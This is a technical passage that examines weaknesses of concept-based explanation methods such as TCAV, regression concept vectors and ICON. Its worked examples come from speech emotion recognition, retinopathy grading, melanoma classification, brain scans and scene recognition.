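Neutral speech scored 0.988 at the joint layer, and the researchers still classed the result as insignificant. Under the original test of Kim and colleagues, which compares the mean score with 0.5, this could hardly happen. Suppose 0.988 is the mean of the 30 fits that the researchers made for each concept. No score can exceed 1, so a mean this high leaves little room for spread, and the standard deviation can be at most about 0.111. The smallest possible value of $t$ is therefore

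$$t = \frac{0.988 - 0.5}{0.111/\sqrt{30}} \approx 24$$

which passes at any usual level.

Asokan and colleagues instead required a difference from at least 40 of 50 random concepts, so neutral speech can fail only if the t-test could not distinguish the scores of 11 or more of them from 0.988. That is quite possible at a layer near the output, where scores tend to lie close to 0 or 1 and about half of the random directions would score close to 1. Nicolson and colleagues use the mean score of random directions as the baseline and report that it is often very close to 0.5. But the scores behind such a mean may all lie near 0 or 1, as with the necktie concept.

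Sadness scored 1 and passed, which looks odd next to the result for neutral speech but may be because a t-test takes spread into account. If all 30 fits gave sadness exactly 1, a random concept that averaged 0.99 with very little spread would count as significantly different, even though a gap of 0.01 has no practical importance. The researchers do not report the random concepts' scores, so readers cannot tell whether sadness scored much higher than they did or only varied less.

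### How the cut selects women

A man would have to speak at the very top of his range to enter a concept set cut at 250 Hz, while a woman could enter it from well within hers. *Iterative Feature Normalization Scheme for Automatic Emotion Detection from Speech* (Busso, Mariooryad and colleagues, 2013) gives the range of the fundamental frequency as 50 to 250 Hz for men and 120 to 500 Hz for women. *Sexual Identity, Gender-Nonconformity, and Acoustic Speech Characteristics* cites a similar normal range for Australian men, 80 to 258 Hz.

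Average voice pitch depends on the speaking task. In *Standardization of acoustic measures for normal voice patterns* (de Felippe, Grillo and Grechi, 2015), 20 women averaged about 206 Hz and 20 men about 119 Hz when holding a vowel. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* reports means of 189 Hz for women and 123 Hz for men reading aloud, with standard deviations of 29 and 28 Hz. *The siren song of vocal fundamental frequency for romantic relationships* notes that strong emotion widens the pitch range. Busso and colleagues kept the sexes balanced across IEMOCAP's five pairs of actors by choosing plays with one female and one male role.

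Suppose, using made-up but plausible figures, that women's utterances average 210 Hz with a standard deviation of 40 Hz, men's average 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 30 Hz, and both are normally distributed. The cut is one standard deviation above the women's mean, so about 16% of their utterances are above it. It is 4.3 standard deviations above the men's mean, so fewer than one in 100,000 of theirs are. In practice, every high-pitched example would come from a woman.

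With equal numbers of utterances from each sex, though, only 8% of the total would pass. The actual figure was 27%, presumably because actors speak at a higher pitch when they play out quarrels and celebrations than people do when they hold a vowel for a researcher. A second set of made-up figures comes closer. It assumes a mean of 250 Hz for women and 150 Hz for men, both with a standard deviation of 50 Hz. Half of the women's utterances and 2.3% of the men's then pass, or 26% overall. Women supply 96% of the high-pitched examples and 34% of the counterexamples. The label correlates slightly more strongly with the speaker's sex (0.54) than with how high the voice is for someone of that sex (0.52).

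A layer with two activations shows how this affects the TCAV score. The first activation is the number of standard deviations by which an utterance's pitch lies above the average for the speaker's sex, and the second is 1 for a woman and -1 for a man. With the second set of figures, the difference between the averages of the two sets of examples is about $(1.2, 1.2)$, so the "high pitch" direction points as much towards "female" as towards "raised voice". An emotion output with gradient $(0, 1)$ depends on the speaker's sex and not on whether the voice is raised, yet its directional derivative is 1.2 and its TCAV score for "high pitch" is 1. An output with gradient $(1, -2)$ is lower for women. Its derivative is $1.2 - 2.4 = -1.2$, so its score is 0 even though the output rises when a speaker raises their voice.

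Asokan and colleagues do not report how many women and men were in each set, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened in the BC-LSTM. The overlap they noticed in the recordings is consistent with it. A sad woman can easily have a higher voice than an angry man, so pooling the two sexes would produce such an overlap even if every actor raised their pitch when angry. With only five women in the database, "high pitch" might largely reflect the voices of one or two of them.

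### Pitch relative to the speaker

The usual remedy is to compare speakers with themselves. Busso and colleagues, in their 2013 work on normalisation, rescale each feature by the speaker's own neutral speech:

$$\hat{f} = \frac{f - \mu_{\text{neu}}}{\sigma_{\text{neu}}}$$

Here $f$ is the value for one utterance, such as its mean pitch, and $\mu_{\text{neu}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{neu}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over the same speaker's neutral utterances. Suppose a woman's neutral speech averages 200 Hz with a standard deviation of 20, and a man's averages 110 Hz with a standard deviation of 15. Her normalised pitch is 2 if she speaks at 240 Hz, and his is 4 if he speaks at 170 Hz. Both pitches are below 250 Hz and would count as low, but he has raised his pitch much more than she has.

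In the two-activation example, a cut on the normalised scale takes equal shares from women and men. Sex cancels out of the difference between the two sets, so the direction points along the first axis only. The derivative along this direction is zero for the output that responds only to sex, and is now positive for the output with gradient $(1, -2)$.

Among the ten IEMOCAP actors, the normalisation visibly reduced the overlap between neutral and angry pitch, but it helped recognition less. When the researchers trained classifiers to tell neutral from emotional speech using 172 sound features, the accuracies with and without normalisation all lay between roughly 64% and 68%, although the improvement was statistically significant. The method requires knowing who is speaking and which of their utterances are neutral. IEMOCAP supplies both, so Asokan and colleagues could have used the method,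 though the emotion labels would still play a minor role in determining which utterances form the baseline.

Pitch has to be measured relative to the speaker's own baseline, even when it is converted from hertz to semitones, the steps of the musical scale. *Acoustic Cue Alignment in Audio Language Models for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) measures mean pitch in semitones before sorting it into bins. Semitones put equal ratios of frequency at equal distances, which suits human hearing, but voices at 210 and 120 Hz are still nearly ten semitones apart.

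Another option is to give the model the speaker's sex as a separate concept. *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (Zhang and Hain, 2026) describes each utterance in words, including one of five pitch levels and the speaker's predicted sex. A language model then chooses the emotion from that description alone. The boundaries between pitch levels were set on all speakers together, so a "very high" voice will still usually be a woman's, but the model can interpret "high" differently when the description also lists the speaker as male. On IEMOCAP, with four emotions, removing the pitch level lowered the score by less than 0.6 points on a 100-point scale (macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all emotions equally). Removing the loudness level lowered it by 2.12 points. The model also had the transcript, so pitch may add little once the words are available. Although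 this is a different kind of model, the result is a reason not to assume that any successful network on these recordings must rely heavily on pitch.

### What a cut discards

Even for a single speaker, a threshold label carries less information than the measurement behind it. Psychologists know this problem well, because they have often split people into "high" and "low" scorers on a test. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the loss for a normally distributed quantity $X$. If $X$ has correlation $r_{XY}$ with some outcome $Y$, and the analyst replaces $X$ with a yes-or-no label $X_D$, the correlation becomes

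$$r_{X_D Y} = r_{XY}\,\frac{h}{\sqrt{pq}}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the proportions above and below the cut, and $h$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. Taking $X$ itself as the outcome makes $r_{XY}$ equal to 1, so the fraction is the correlation between the label and the original measurement. For a cut at the median it is $0.399/0.5$, or 0.80. With 27% above the cut, $h$ is 0.331 and the fraction is about 0.745. Squaring these gives the share of the variation that the label retains, 64% and 55%. (The pitch of men and women pooled has two humps rather than one, so the figures are only a guide for the 250 Hz cut.)

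In one simulated sample of 50 observations, a correlation of 0.30 was statistically significant. After a median split, it fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. For tests of this kind, a median split reduces statistical power about as much as discarding 36% of the sample, and cuts further from the middle reduce it more.

Cutting quantities in two can also make an irrelevant one appear to have an effect. MacCallum and colleagues constructed 100 observations in which an outcome depended on only one of two quantities, which had a correlation of 0.50. An ordinary regression gave the irrelevant quantity a coefficient of 0.00, but when they split both quantities at the median, it appeared to have a significant effect. This happens because the first quantity's label loses some of the information in that quantity, and the second label, being correlated with it, supplies part of what is missing.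 Pitch and loudness often rise together in speech, so an analyst who cut both in two and used the labels to predict a network's answers could find that loudness mattered to a network that used only pitch.

They also warn that a fixed cut produces different groups in different populations. A 250 Hz cut would leave the concept set nearly empty in a database of male speakers and might admit nearly everyone in a database of girls' voices, though both sets would be labelled "high pitch".

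Researchers still cut continuous measurements in two, which is convenient because a linear classifier needs two groups. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) turns mean pitch and other continuous measurements of speech into 55 yes-or-no concepts, most of them for the high or low end of a scale. But a single cut hides where on the scale an effect occurs. Zhang and Hain used a database in which actors speak the same sentences in six emotions. When they removed speech rate from the descriptions, 48% of the "neutral" answers became "disgust", and all of the changed answers came from the two fastest of the five speech-rate levels.

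### Polarity from a word list

The third concept of Asokan and colleagues, the polarity of the words, is also a threshold label. TextBlob, a standard program, scores each transcript from -1 to 1 by taking a weighted average of the sentiment of its words. The researchers obtained 1,361 positive and 792 negative examples but do not state the cutoff. Their table puts neutral utterances on the positive side, with happy and excited ones. Yet they write that neutral and sad phrases have a polarity of about zero, where one would expect the cutoff to be. Many labels may therefore depend on very small differences in score. A word list also has trouble with tone, as when an airline passenger replies "great" to the news that their luggage is lost.

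At the text-only layer, the concept scored high for every emotion except sadness and neutrality. The concept's examples contrast positive words with negative ones, rather than strong words with mild ones, so a high score for anger means that a step towards positive wording makes the network more likely to answer "angry". This conflicts with the paper's own definition, in which negative emotions have negative polarity. The researchers count the result as a confirmation because they interpret the score as a measure of strength of feeling, and they expect aroused speech to use more strongly charged words.

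### Fitting the direction to the measurements

An analyst who already has a number for each example does not need to split the examples at a threshold. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier in TCAV with a linear regression. Their network classified microscope images of small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contained breast-cancer tumour, with 92.4% accuracy. Pathologists who grade such tumours look at the cell nuclei, which in cancer tend to vary in size, shape and texture. Calling nuclear size present or absent makes little sense. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, a 2020 review, makes the same point about texture and shape in medical images generally.

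For the measurements they used a separate collection of images in which the outline of every nucleus was already marked, and took 300 patches of breast tissue from it. For each patch $x_j$ they computed a number $c_j$, such as the average area of the nuclei. They then looked for the vector $v_C$ that best predicts this number from the activations $\Phi(x_j)$ at a chosen layer:

$$c_j \approx v_C \cdot \Phi(x_j)$$

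Least squares gives the vector that minimises the sum of the squared errors. This regression concept vector points towards larger nuclei, as an ordinary concept direction points towards stripes. As in TCAV, the next step is to compute the directional derivative $S$, here of the network's tumour probability, for each test patch.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of $S$, so they proposed a second score, Br, for "bidirectional relevance":

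$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression accounts for, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ over the test patches. If $R^2$ is 0.6, the mean 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.1, Br is 1.2. If the standard deviation is 0.4 instead, Br falls to 0.3 because the effect is less consistent. Finally, all the scores are divided by the largest absolute value among the concepts tested, so that they lie between -1 and 1.

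They tested six measures. Three described the form of the nuclei: their area, their elongation (eccentricity), and the Euler coefficient, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. The other three described texture inside the nuclei. Contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so more contrast pushed the network towards "tumour". Texture correlation, which is high when a pixel's brightness is easy to predict from its neighbours, had the opposite effect, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of -1. Both results agree with the grading rules, in which unusually dark-staining nuclei are a warning sign.

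The regression also revealed concepts that the network had not learned. For the Euler coefficient, $R^2$ was unstable and close to zero on average, so the fitted vectors may have been little better than random. In t-tests over 30 repetitions, the TCAV score for this concept had a p-value of 0.01, at the threshold the researchers had set, while Br had a p-value of 1.0. For eccentricity, the p-values were 0.02 for TCAV and 0.30 for Br. Multiplying by $R^2$ is appropriate here because a direction that cannot predict the measurement should not be named after it. But the analyst should compute $R^2$ on examples left out of the fit, because least squares can usually fit any list of numbers perfectly, even random ones, when a layer has more activations than there are patches.

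Br is less convincing as a measure of how much the network relies on a concept. Consider the last layer before the output, where the tumour probability is $f$ and the output weights are $w$. The derivative for patch $i$ is

$$S_i = f_i(1 - f_i)\; w \cdot v_C$$

The factor $w \cdot v_C$ contains the whole effect of the concept and is the same for every patch, so dividing the mean by the standard deviation cancels everything but its sign. At this layer, the size of Br therefore ranks the concepts only by $R^2$, which measures how well the activations encode them, and a concept with a tiny effect on the output can rank first. At earlier layers the ratio can differ between concepts, but it still favors consistent effects over large ones. The rescaling also makes the scores relative. Texture correlation scored -1 because it was the strongest of the six concepts, and adding a stronger seventh would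 have moved its score closer to zero.

### What the measured quantity stands for

Regression avoids the cut but still mixes pitch with the speaker's sex. In the two-activation layer, with women averaging 250 Hz, men 150 Hz, and a standard deviation of 50 Hz for both, an utterance's pitch is $200 + 50r + 50s$, where $r$ is the first activation and $s$ the second. A regression on these values, with a constant term, fits perfectly ($R^2 = 1$) and gives the vector $(50, 50)$, which points as much towards "female" as the direction from the 250 Hz cut did. Only a regression on pitch relative to the speaker would give a vector along the first axis.

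For speech, *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024) describes another way to keep the measurements continuous. The method finds the internal numbers of a speech network that matter most for recognising a given emotion. If these numbers predict both the emotion and a property such as pitch better than the full set does, the researchers infer that the property is important for that emotion. In two databases of acted speech, energy features ranked first in importance and frequency features, which include pitch, ranked second. The inference is indirect because the same internal numbers could carry both pitch and something else that the emotion classifier uses.

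A continuous measurement can also be accurate without measuring the intended concept. Graziani and colleagues wanted to test a grading rule about pleomorphism, the extent to which nuclei differ from one another, but they measured the average area of the nuclei in each patch. A patch of uniformly large nuclei has a high average but little variation, while a mixture of very small and very large nuclei may have an ordinary average. The standard deviation of the areas within a patch would have been closer to the rule. Contrast has a similar weakness, because hospitals stain their slides differently and a stronger stain can also raise the contrast of healthy nuclei.

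Pitch is also a proxy for something broader. Averaging pitch over an utterance can give the same value for a steady voice and one that starts high and ends low. Busso and colleagues found in 2009 that both the mean and the range of pitch were among the features that best distinguished emotional from neutral speech. If the concept is meant to be "sounds worked up", a better test of the measurement would be to have listeners rate each speaker's utterances and check which pitch measure agrees with their ratings.

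## Medical images: a mismatch read as a fault in the network

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, which is called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors grade it from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), using written criteria that list the signs of each grade. An analyst who expects a sign to matter for a grade can therefore rely on a medical standard, which is better support than a guess about how lively people look when they are excited.

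Kim and colleagues tested a network that predicts these five grades, using the diagnostic signs as concepts. At grade 4, the scores agreed with the criteria. They were high for laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina and new blood vessels, and low for venous beading, which *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes as the non-diagnostic sign in this test.

Level 1, or mild disease, produced a mismatch. At this level microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls, should be the only abnormality. They scored high, but so did a sign labelled HMA, which is more common at level 2. The network also often graded level 1 photographs as level 2. Kim and colleagues connected the two observations and treated the high HMA score as a clue to the network's error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1. (Asokan and colleagues, by contrast,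 put their unexpected scores down partly to their own examples.)

### What the over-grading adds

Any of the five explanations of a mismatch, including a poor concept set, could account for an unexpected score. But the over-grading can be observed without a concept set, because it appears in the network's answers. If the network uses a level 2 sign as evidence when grading mild cases, it should confuse mild with moderate disease, and it did. This makes Kim and colleagues' reading more plausible than the score alone could.

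The connection is looser than it seems, though. The TCAV score for level 1 measures whether a step towards HMA raises the level 1 output. Over-grading depends on whether the level 2 output rises more:

$$(\nabla h_2 - \nabla h_1) \cdot v_{\text{HMA}} > 0$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs for levels 1 and 2 and $v_{\text{HMA}}$ is the concept direction. Suppose the step raises the level 1 output by 1 and the level 2 output by 3. HMA then has a score of 1 for level 1, and it also pushes the network towards the wrong grade. If the step raises the level 1 output by 3 and the level 2 output by 1, the score is still 1, but HMA now protects against over-grading. In both cases, the doctor's correction, taken literally, would lower the level 1 output and make over-grading more likely. Kim and colleagues do not report how HMA affects the level 2 output on level 1 photographs, which is the number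 their reading needs.

### Other causes of the same pattern

Over-grading can also come from the rule that turns outputs into grades. For the retinopathy task, Kim and colleagues cite *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). The network in that study graded 74 of 125 mild cases as moderate, but only 3 of 144 moderate cases as mild. It also graded 36 of the moderate cases as severe, so the over-grading was not limited to level 1.

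Krause and colleagues attribute this to a deliberate choice. They made their system very sensitive because a screening program should miss as few patients as possible. The system considers the most severe grade first, assigns that grade if its probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise moves down to the next. With a threshold of 0.3 for moderate disease, for example, it grades a photograph as moderate when the probabilities are 0.5 for mild and 0.4 for moderate. Kim and colleagues do not say whether their network used such thresholds. If it did, the over-grading may have arisen after the network produced the outputs that TCAV examines, and HMA need not have contributed.

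The HMA direction may also include microaneurysms. The paper defines HMA only as "aneurysms", but in retinal grading HMA usually stands for haemorrhages and microaneurysms together. Even if every HMA example showed a haemorrhage, many would probably show microaneurysms too, and a small haemorrhage looks much like a microaneurysm. In a photograph 299 pixels wide, a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less.

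A layer with two activations shows how this can affect the score. Let the first activation respond to small red dots and the second to larger blots. The average activations are $(0,0)$ for photographs with neither lesion, $(1,0)$ for those with only microaneurysms, and $(1,1)$ for the HMA examples. Let the level 1 output have the gradient $(2,-1)$, so that dots raise it and blots lower it, as a doctor would want. If the counterexamples show neither lesion, the HMA direction is $(1,1)$. The derivative along it is $2 - 1 = 1$, which is positive, so HMA scores 1 for mild disease even though the network follows the criteria.

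Kim and colleagues used pictures of the other signs as counterexamples, which removes part of this problem. If a quarter of the counterexamples show microaneurysms, the direction becomes $(0.75, 1)$ and the derivative falls to 0.5 but stays positive. If all of them do, the direction is $(0,1)$, the derivative is $-1$, and the score drops to 0.

The mismatch may also come from the graders. Krause and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three ophthalmologists with a consensus that three retina specialists reached by discussion. Of 193 disagreements, 69 involved a missed microaneurysm and 30 involved whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. When there are no other findings, that distinction determines whether the grade is mild or moderate. Of the 125 cases that the specialists finally graded as mild, the ophthalmologists had graded only 38 as mild, with 67 graded as healthy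 and 19 as moderate.

Krause and colleagues trained their network on grades that had not gone through such discussions. For many patients, graders looked at three photographs of an eye and gave all three the same grade, so a photograph could be labelled "moderate" because of a haemorrhage visible only in another one. A network trained on such labels may learn that microaneurysms alone sometimes count as moderate disease. It would then be reproducing its labels correctly, and the error would be in the labels.

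By the criteria, a level 1 photograph contains no haemorrhages. Weight on haemorrhages can therefore cause over-grading only if the network mistakes something else for a haemorrhage, or if the photograph's label is wrong. These two explanations lead to different predictions, and both may be true.

| Reading | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The network confuses the two lesions | Edit the microaneurysms out of over-graded mild photographs | The level 2 output falls more than the level 1 output |
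| The HMA direction mixes the two lesions | Refit it with counterexamples that all show microaneurysms | HMA no longer scores high for level 1 |
| The graders missed haemorrhages | Have several specialists re-examine the over-graded photographs together | Many of them show haemorrhages |
| The thresholds cause the over-grading | Assign each photograph the grade with the highest output | Most of the over-grading disappears |

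Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, used a design close to the second test. They took their concept labels from photographs with outlined lesions and balanced the other lesions between the concept set and the counterexamples, with 45 photographs in each. In their network, microaneurysms were the most important sign at level 1, as the criteria imply. This result shows that the expected pattern can appear once the other lesions are balanced, but because the network was different, it does not show what happened in the earlier one.

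Storås and Sundgaard also found a mismatch. At level 2, the highest-ranked sign was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with level 3. The researchers looked at the photographs and found that several level 2 eyes did have such vessels, so they judged the network's behaviour reasonable. They do not say how many eyes had them, but inspecting the photographs gave them a basis for choosing between a fault in the network and a wrong expectation.

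### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept direction entangled when it also encodes a second concept. Let $v_1$ be the direction for concept 1, $A_2^+$ the activations of the examples of concept 2, and $A_2^-$ the activations of its counterexamples. The direction is entangled with concept 2 if

$$a^+ \cdot v_1 > a^- \cdot v_1 \quad \text{for every } a^+ \in A_2^+ \text{ and every } a^- \in A_2^-$$

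For example, a "red" direction is entangled with "triangle" if every picture of triangles lies further along it than every counterexample for "triangle". Taken literally, this condition is so strict that many directions would fail it even for their own concept, because the classifiers behind them typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues compare cosine similarities between directions and plot how far the pictures of each concept lie along a direction.

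The researchers built a dataset called Elements to study entanglement where the right answer is known. Each picture contains four simple shapes that vary in colour, texture, size and position, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". The researchers control which combinations occur. In one version, all colours, shapes and textures combine freely. In a second, only triangles can be red, and in a third, triangles are also always red. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as directions from repeated fits of the same concept.

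In the version where only triangles are red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of that class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the score to entanglement. They consider it unlikely that the network uses red, because it recognised striped triangles in all 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures that contained them.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because perfect accuracy shows only that the network does not need red. It may still use red when red is present. Every red shape in this version is a triangle, so the network could classify any red striped shape as a striped triangle, whatever its outline, and never be wrong. It could recognise the blue and green triangles by their outlines. Testing the network on a red striped square would show whether it uses red this way, and such an image is easy to make because the dataset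 is synthetic.

Elements also shows that a score can have the wrong sign. The concept "cross" should count against the class "solid red squares" or have no effect on it. It had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, even though classifiers recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer tested. For 38 of 690 pairs of class and concept, the layers were split about evenly between positive and negative influence. An analyst who tests only one layer would not notice the disagreement.

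### How the counterexamples changed a melanoma test

Nicolson and colleagues then studied a network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. It performed well, with an area under the curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As concepts, they used 12 clinical features that experts had labelled in another collection of images, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). They also labelled three possible distractions by hand: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept had 70 examples and 30 sets of random counterexamples.

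With random skin images as counterexamples, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers therefore tried images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, still below the 80 to 90% for the distractions.

The TCAV scores looked convincing with either set of counterexamples. Irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers. From these scores alone, an analyst could have reported that the network works much like a human expert.

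Before trusting the scores, Nicolson and colleagues wrote down which concepts should be similar and which opposed, then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of concept directions. They expected the directions for regular and irregular versions of a feature to have negative cosine similarity, or at least to be less similar to each other than to those for other concepts.

With "absent" images as counterexamples, the opposite often happened. The direction for regular vascular structures had zero or negative similarity with every other concept except irregular vascular structures, where the similarity was 0.11. This value is small, but it is evidence because it was the only positive one. The pattern disappeared with random counterexamples. Only the counterexamples had changed, whereas replacing a whole dataset changes both the concept examples and the counterexamples.

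Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the opposed concepts became similar because they shared counterexamples. For example, suppose one activation responds to visible blood vessels and another to their regularity. The average activations are $(0,0)$ for images without vessels, $(2,1)$ for those with regular vessels, and $(2,-1)$ for those with irregular vessels. Using the images without vessels as counterexamples for both concepts gives the directions $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. Their cosine similarity is $3/5 = 0.6$ because both directions mostly represent the presence of visible vessels.

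Now suppose that 60% of the random counterexamples show vessels, half of them regular and half irregular. The average of the counterexamples is $(1.2, 0)$, and the directions become $(0.8, 1)$ and $(0.8, -1)$. The cosine similarity falls to about $-0.22$, although no image in either concept set has changed.

The TCAV score can stay the same despite this change. If the melanoma output has the gradient $(1,0)$, it responds to vessels but not to their regularity. "Irregular vessels" then scores 1 with both sets of counterexamples, and so does "regular vessels". To isolate regularity, an analyst could compare the two kinds of vessels directly, which gives the direction $(0,2)$ and a derivative of zero.

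Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical directions could give meaningful scores. The random counterexamples produced inaccurate classifiers, and the "absent" ones produced directions that did not match their names. The scores therefore do not show whether the network follows the dermatologists' criteria. Because the scores agreed with the expectation, no mismatch prompted a check, and the same fault would have been easy to overlook.

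The distractions were easier to recognise but also depended on the examples. The "dark borders" direction relied mainly on the top of the image. The classifiers became more accurate when the researchers randomly flipped the examples, which suggests that the original set had favoured borders in certain positions. For rulers, the scores pointed towards melanoma at one layer and away from it at another, although the classifiers' accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers drew no conclusion about rulers.

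### Testing many concepts together

Comparing directions in pairs becomes unwieldy with dozens of related concepts. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose analysing the concepts jointly. Their method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and the outcome the network predicts, such as melanoma.

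The calculation first looks for a weighted combination of activations and a weighted combination of labels that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts this shared pattern and repeats the search on what remains. For each pattern, it then adds the labels to a regression one at a time, starting with the label that has the largest weight. Each label gets credit only for the variation that earlier labels have not explained. The shares satisfy

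$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

where $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share credited to label $c_k$, counting the outcome as a label, and $\sigma^2$ is the unexplained share.

The order in which concepts enter matters when their labels are correlated. Suppose a network's output is $0.6z_1 + 0.5z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two concepts with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The two have nearly equal influence, but $z_1$ enters first and is credited with everything they share, so it receives 79% of the output's variation and $z_2$ receives 21%. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, and it does that well, but it also makes an explanation look tidier than the network may be.

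They tested the method on skin-cancer networks by adding a dark surround, like the view through a microscope, to some of the melanoma images. As the proportion of training melanomas with the surround rose from 0 to 90% across networks, ICON's share for the surround at the final output rose from about 0 to 43% of the total for all labelled concepts and outcomes. They then tested the network trained without the surround on sets of images in which the correlation between the surround and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the surround stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the share from ordinary probes rose to as much as 12% and TCAV-based scores stayed high.

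Rane and colleagues count those higher scores as false positives, since the network could not have learned the surround as a shortcut. This is reasonable for a probe, which only measures whether the surround can be read from the activations, but less clearly so for TCAV, because a network can be sensitive to something absent from its training data. ICON's result is most informative at the lower correlations, because at 0.94 the surround and the melanoma label are nearly interchangeable, and the rule assigns what they share to whichever has the larger weight.

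Examining concepts separately can mislead, as a test on brain scans showed. A network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy. Probes ranked the person's sex, body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking itself highly, so the network might have found a real sign of drinking in the brain. In the ICON analysis, sex had the largest share of any concept at the final output, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more once sex was accounted for. Rane and colleagues then trained a network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing had disappeared. This result is stronger evidence than the ICON shares alone because it does not depend on how ICON divides shared variation.

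In a second network, which predicted age from brain scans, separate probes ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because retired people tend to be older. ICON gave it a share close to zero. Rane and colleagues tested whether each of eight concepts was still related to the prediction after accounting for age and the other seven. Employment status showed no significant relation. Scan date showed the strongest, although its probe score was only 0.001 and it was not among the probes' top five. ICON ranked scan date first after age, with a share of 0.4%, so the effect was real but small.

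About 22% of the variation in the predicted age remained unexplained. It may come from concepts that were not on the list, or from listed concepts that the network encodes in a way a linear method cannot detect. Rane and colleagues cannot yet distinguish between these two sources.

ICON also depends on its labels. The labels for sex came mostly from health records, and the researchers had inserted the dark surrounds themselves, so these labels are unusually reliable. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method designed to test tens of thousands of concepts, using another AI model to label the images. At that scale, people can check only a small sample by hand. If the labelling model regularly mislabels hairs as ruler marks, the "ruler" direction will partly encode hair, and analysing all the concepts together will not correct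 the error.

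## Everyday objects: one name, two sets of photographs

Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a dog, whereas labeling a skin lesion may take an expert. Annotators have outlined the dogs, chairs and sofas in large collections of photographs, so analysts have good labels for these concepts. Analysts tend to assume that any collection with a "dog" label defines the same concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by explaining one network twice, each time with a different collection.

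### One network, two explanations

The network, a ResNet18, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. The two collections, ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103), are both part of a larger labelled collection called Broden. The network and the methods stayed the same, so any difference between the explanations had to come from the photographs or their labels.

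The simplest method was a regression that predicts the network's answer from the list of objects in each photograph. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, which keeps the explanation short. These were the concepts with the largest weights for four of the scenes:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
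| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Base rates, the share of photographs in which a concept appears, probably explain the dog in the corn field. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal photographs (roughly 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k photographs (roughly 100). A yes-or-no label with base rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.106 for dogs in Pascal and 0.005 in ADE20k. The same weight on "dog" therefore accounts for about 21 times as much variation in Pascal, and is much more likely to remain after the penalty is applied. An analyst who used only ADE20k would probably never learn whether dogs matter to this network.

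Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried NetDissect, which names each neuron after the labelled object whose outline best overlaps the regions of photographs where the neuron responds strongly. It named neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The main text reports very different names for 60 of 123 neurons, but the appendix reports 69 and lists them in a table, including two that changed only from "car" to "bus".

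A neuron can respond to two things, so the two names could both be right, but the researchers found that only 7 of the 69 neurons overlapped well with both concepts. This check is flawed because a bus is labeled "autobus" in ADE20k. All nine neurons on the list that were named "bus" using Pascal have an overlap of exactly zero with "bus" in ADE20k, as one would expect if ADE20k had no such label. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in vocabulary.

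### Directions nearly at right angles

For TCAV, the researchers fitted a concept direction on each collection for 32 fairly common concepts and compared the two directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two directions, and dividing by their lengths leaves only the angle between them.

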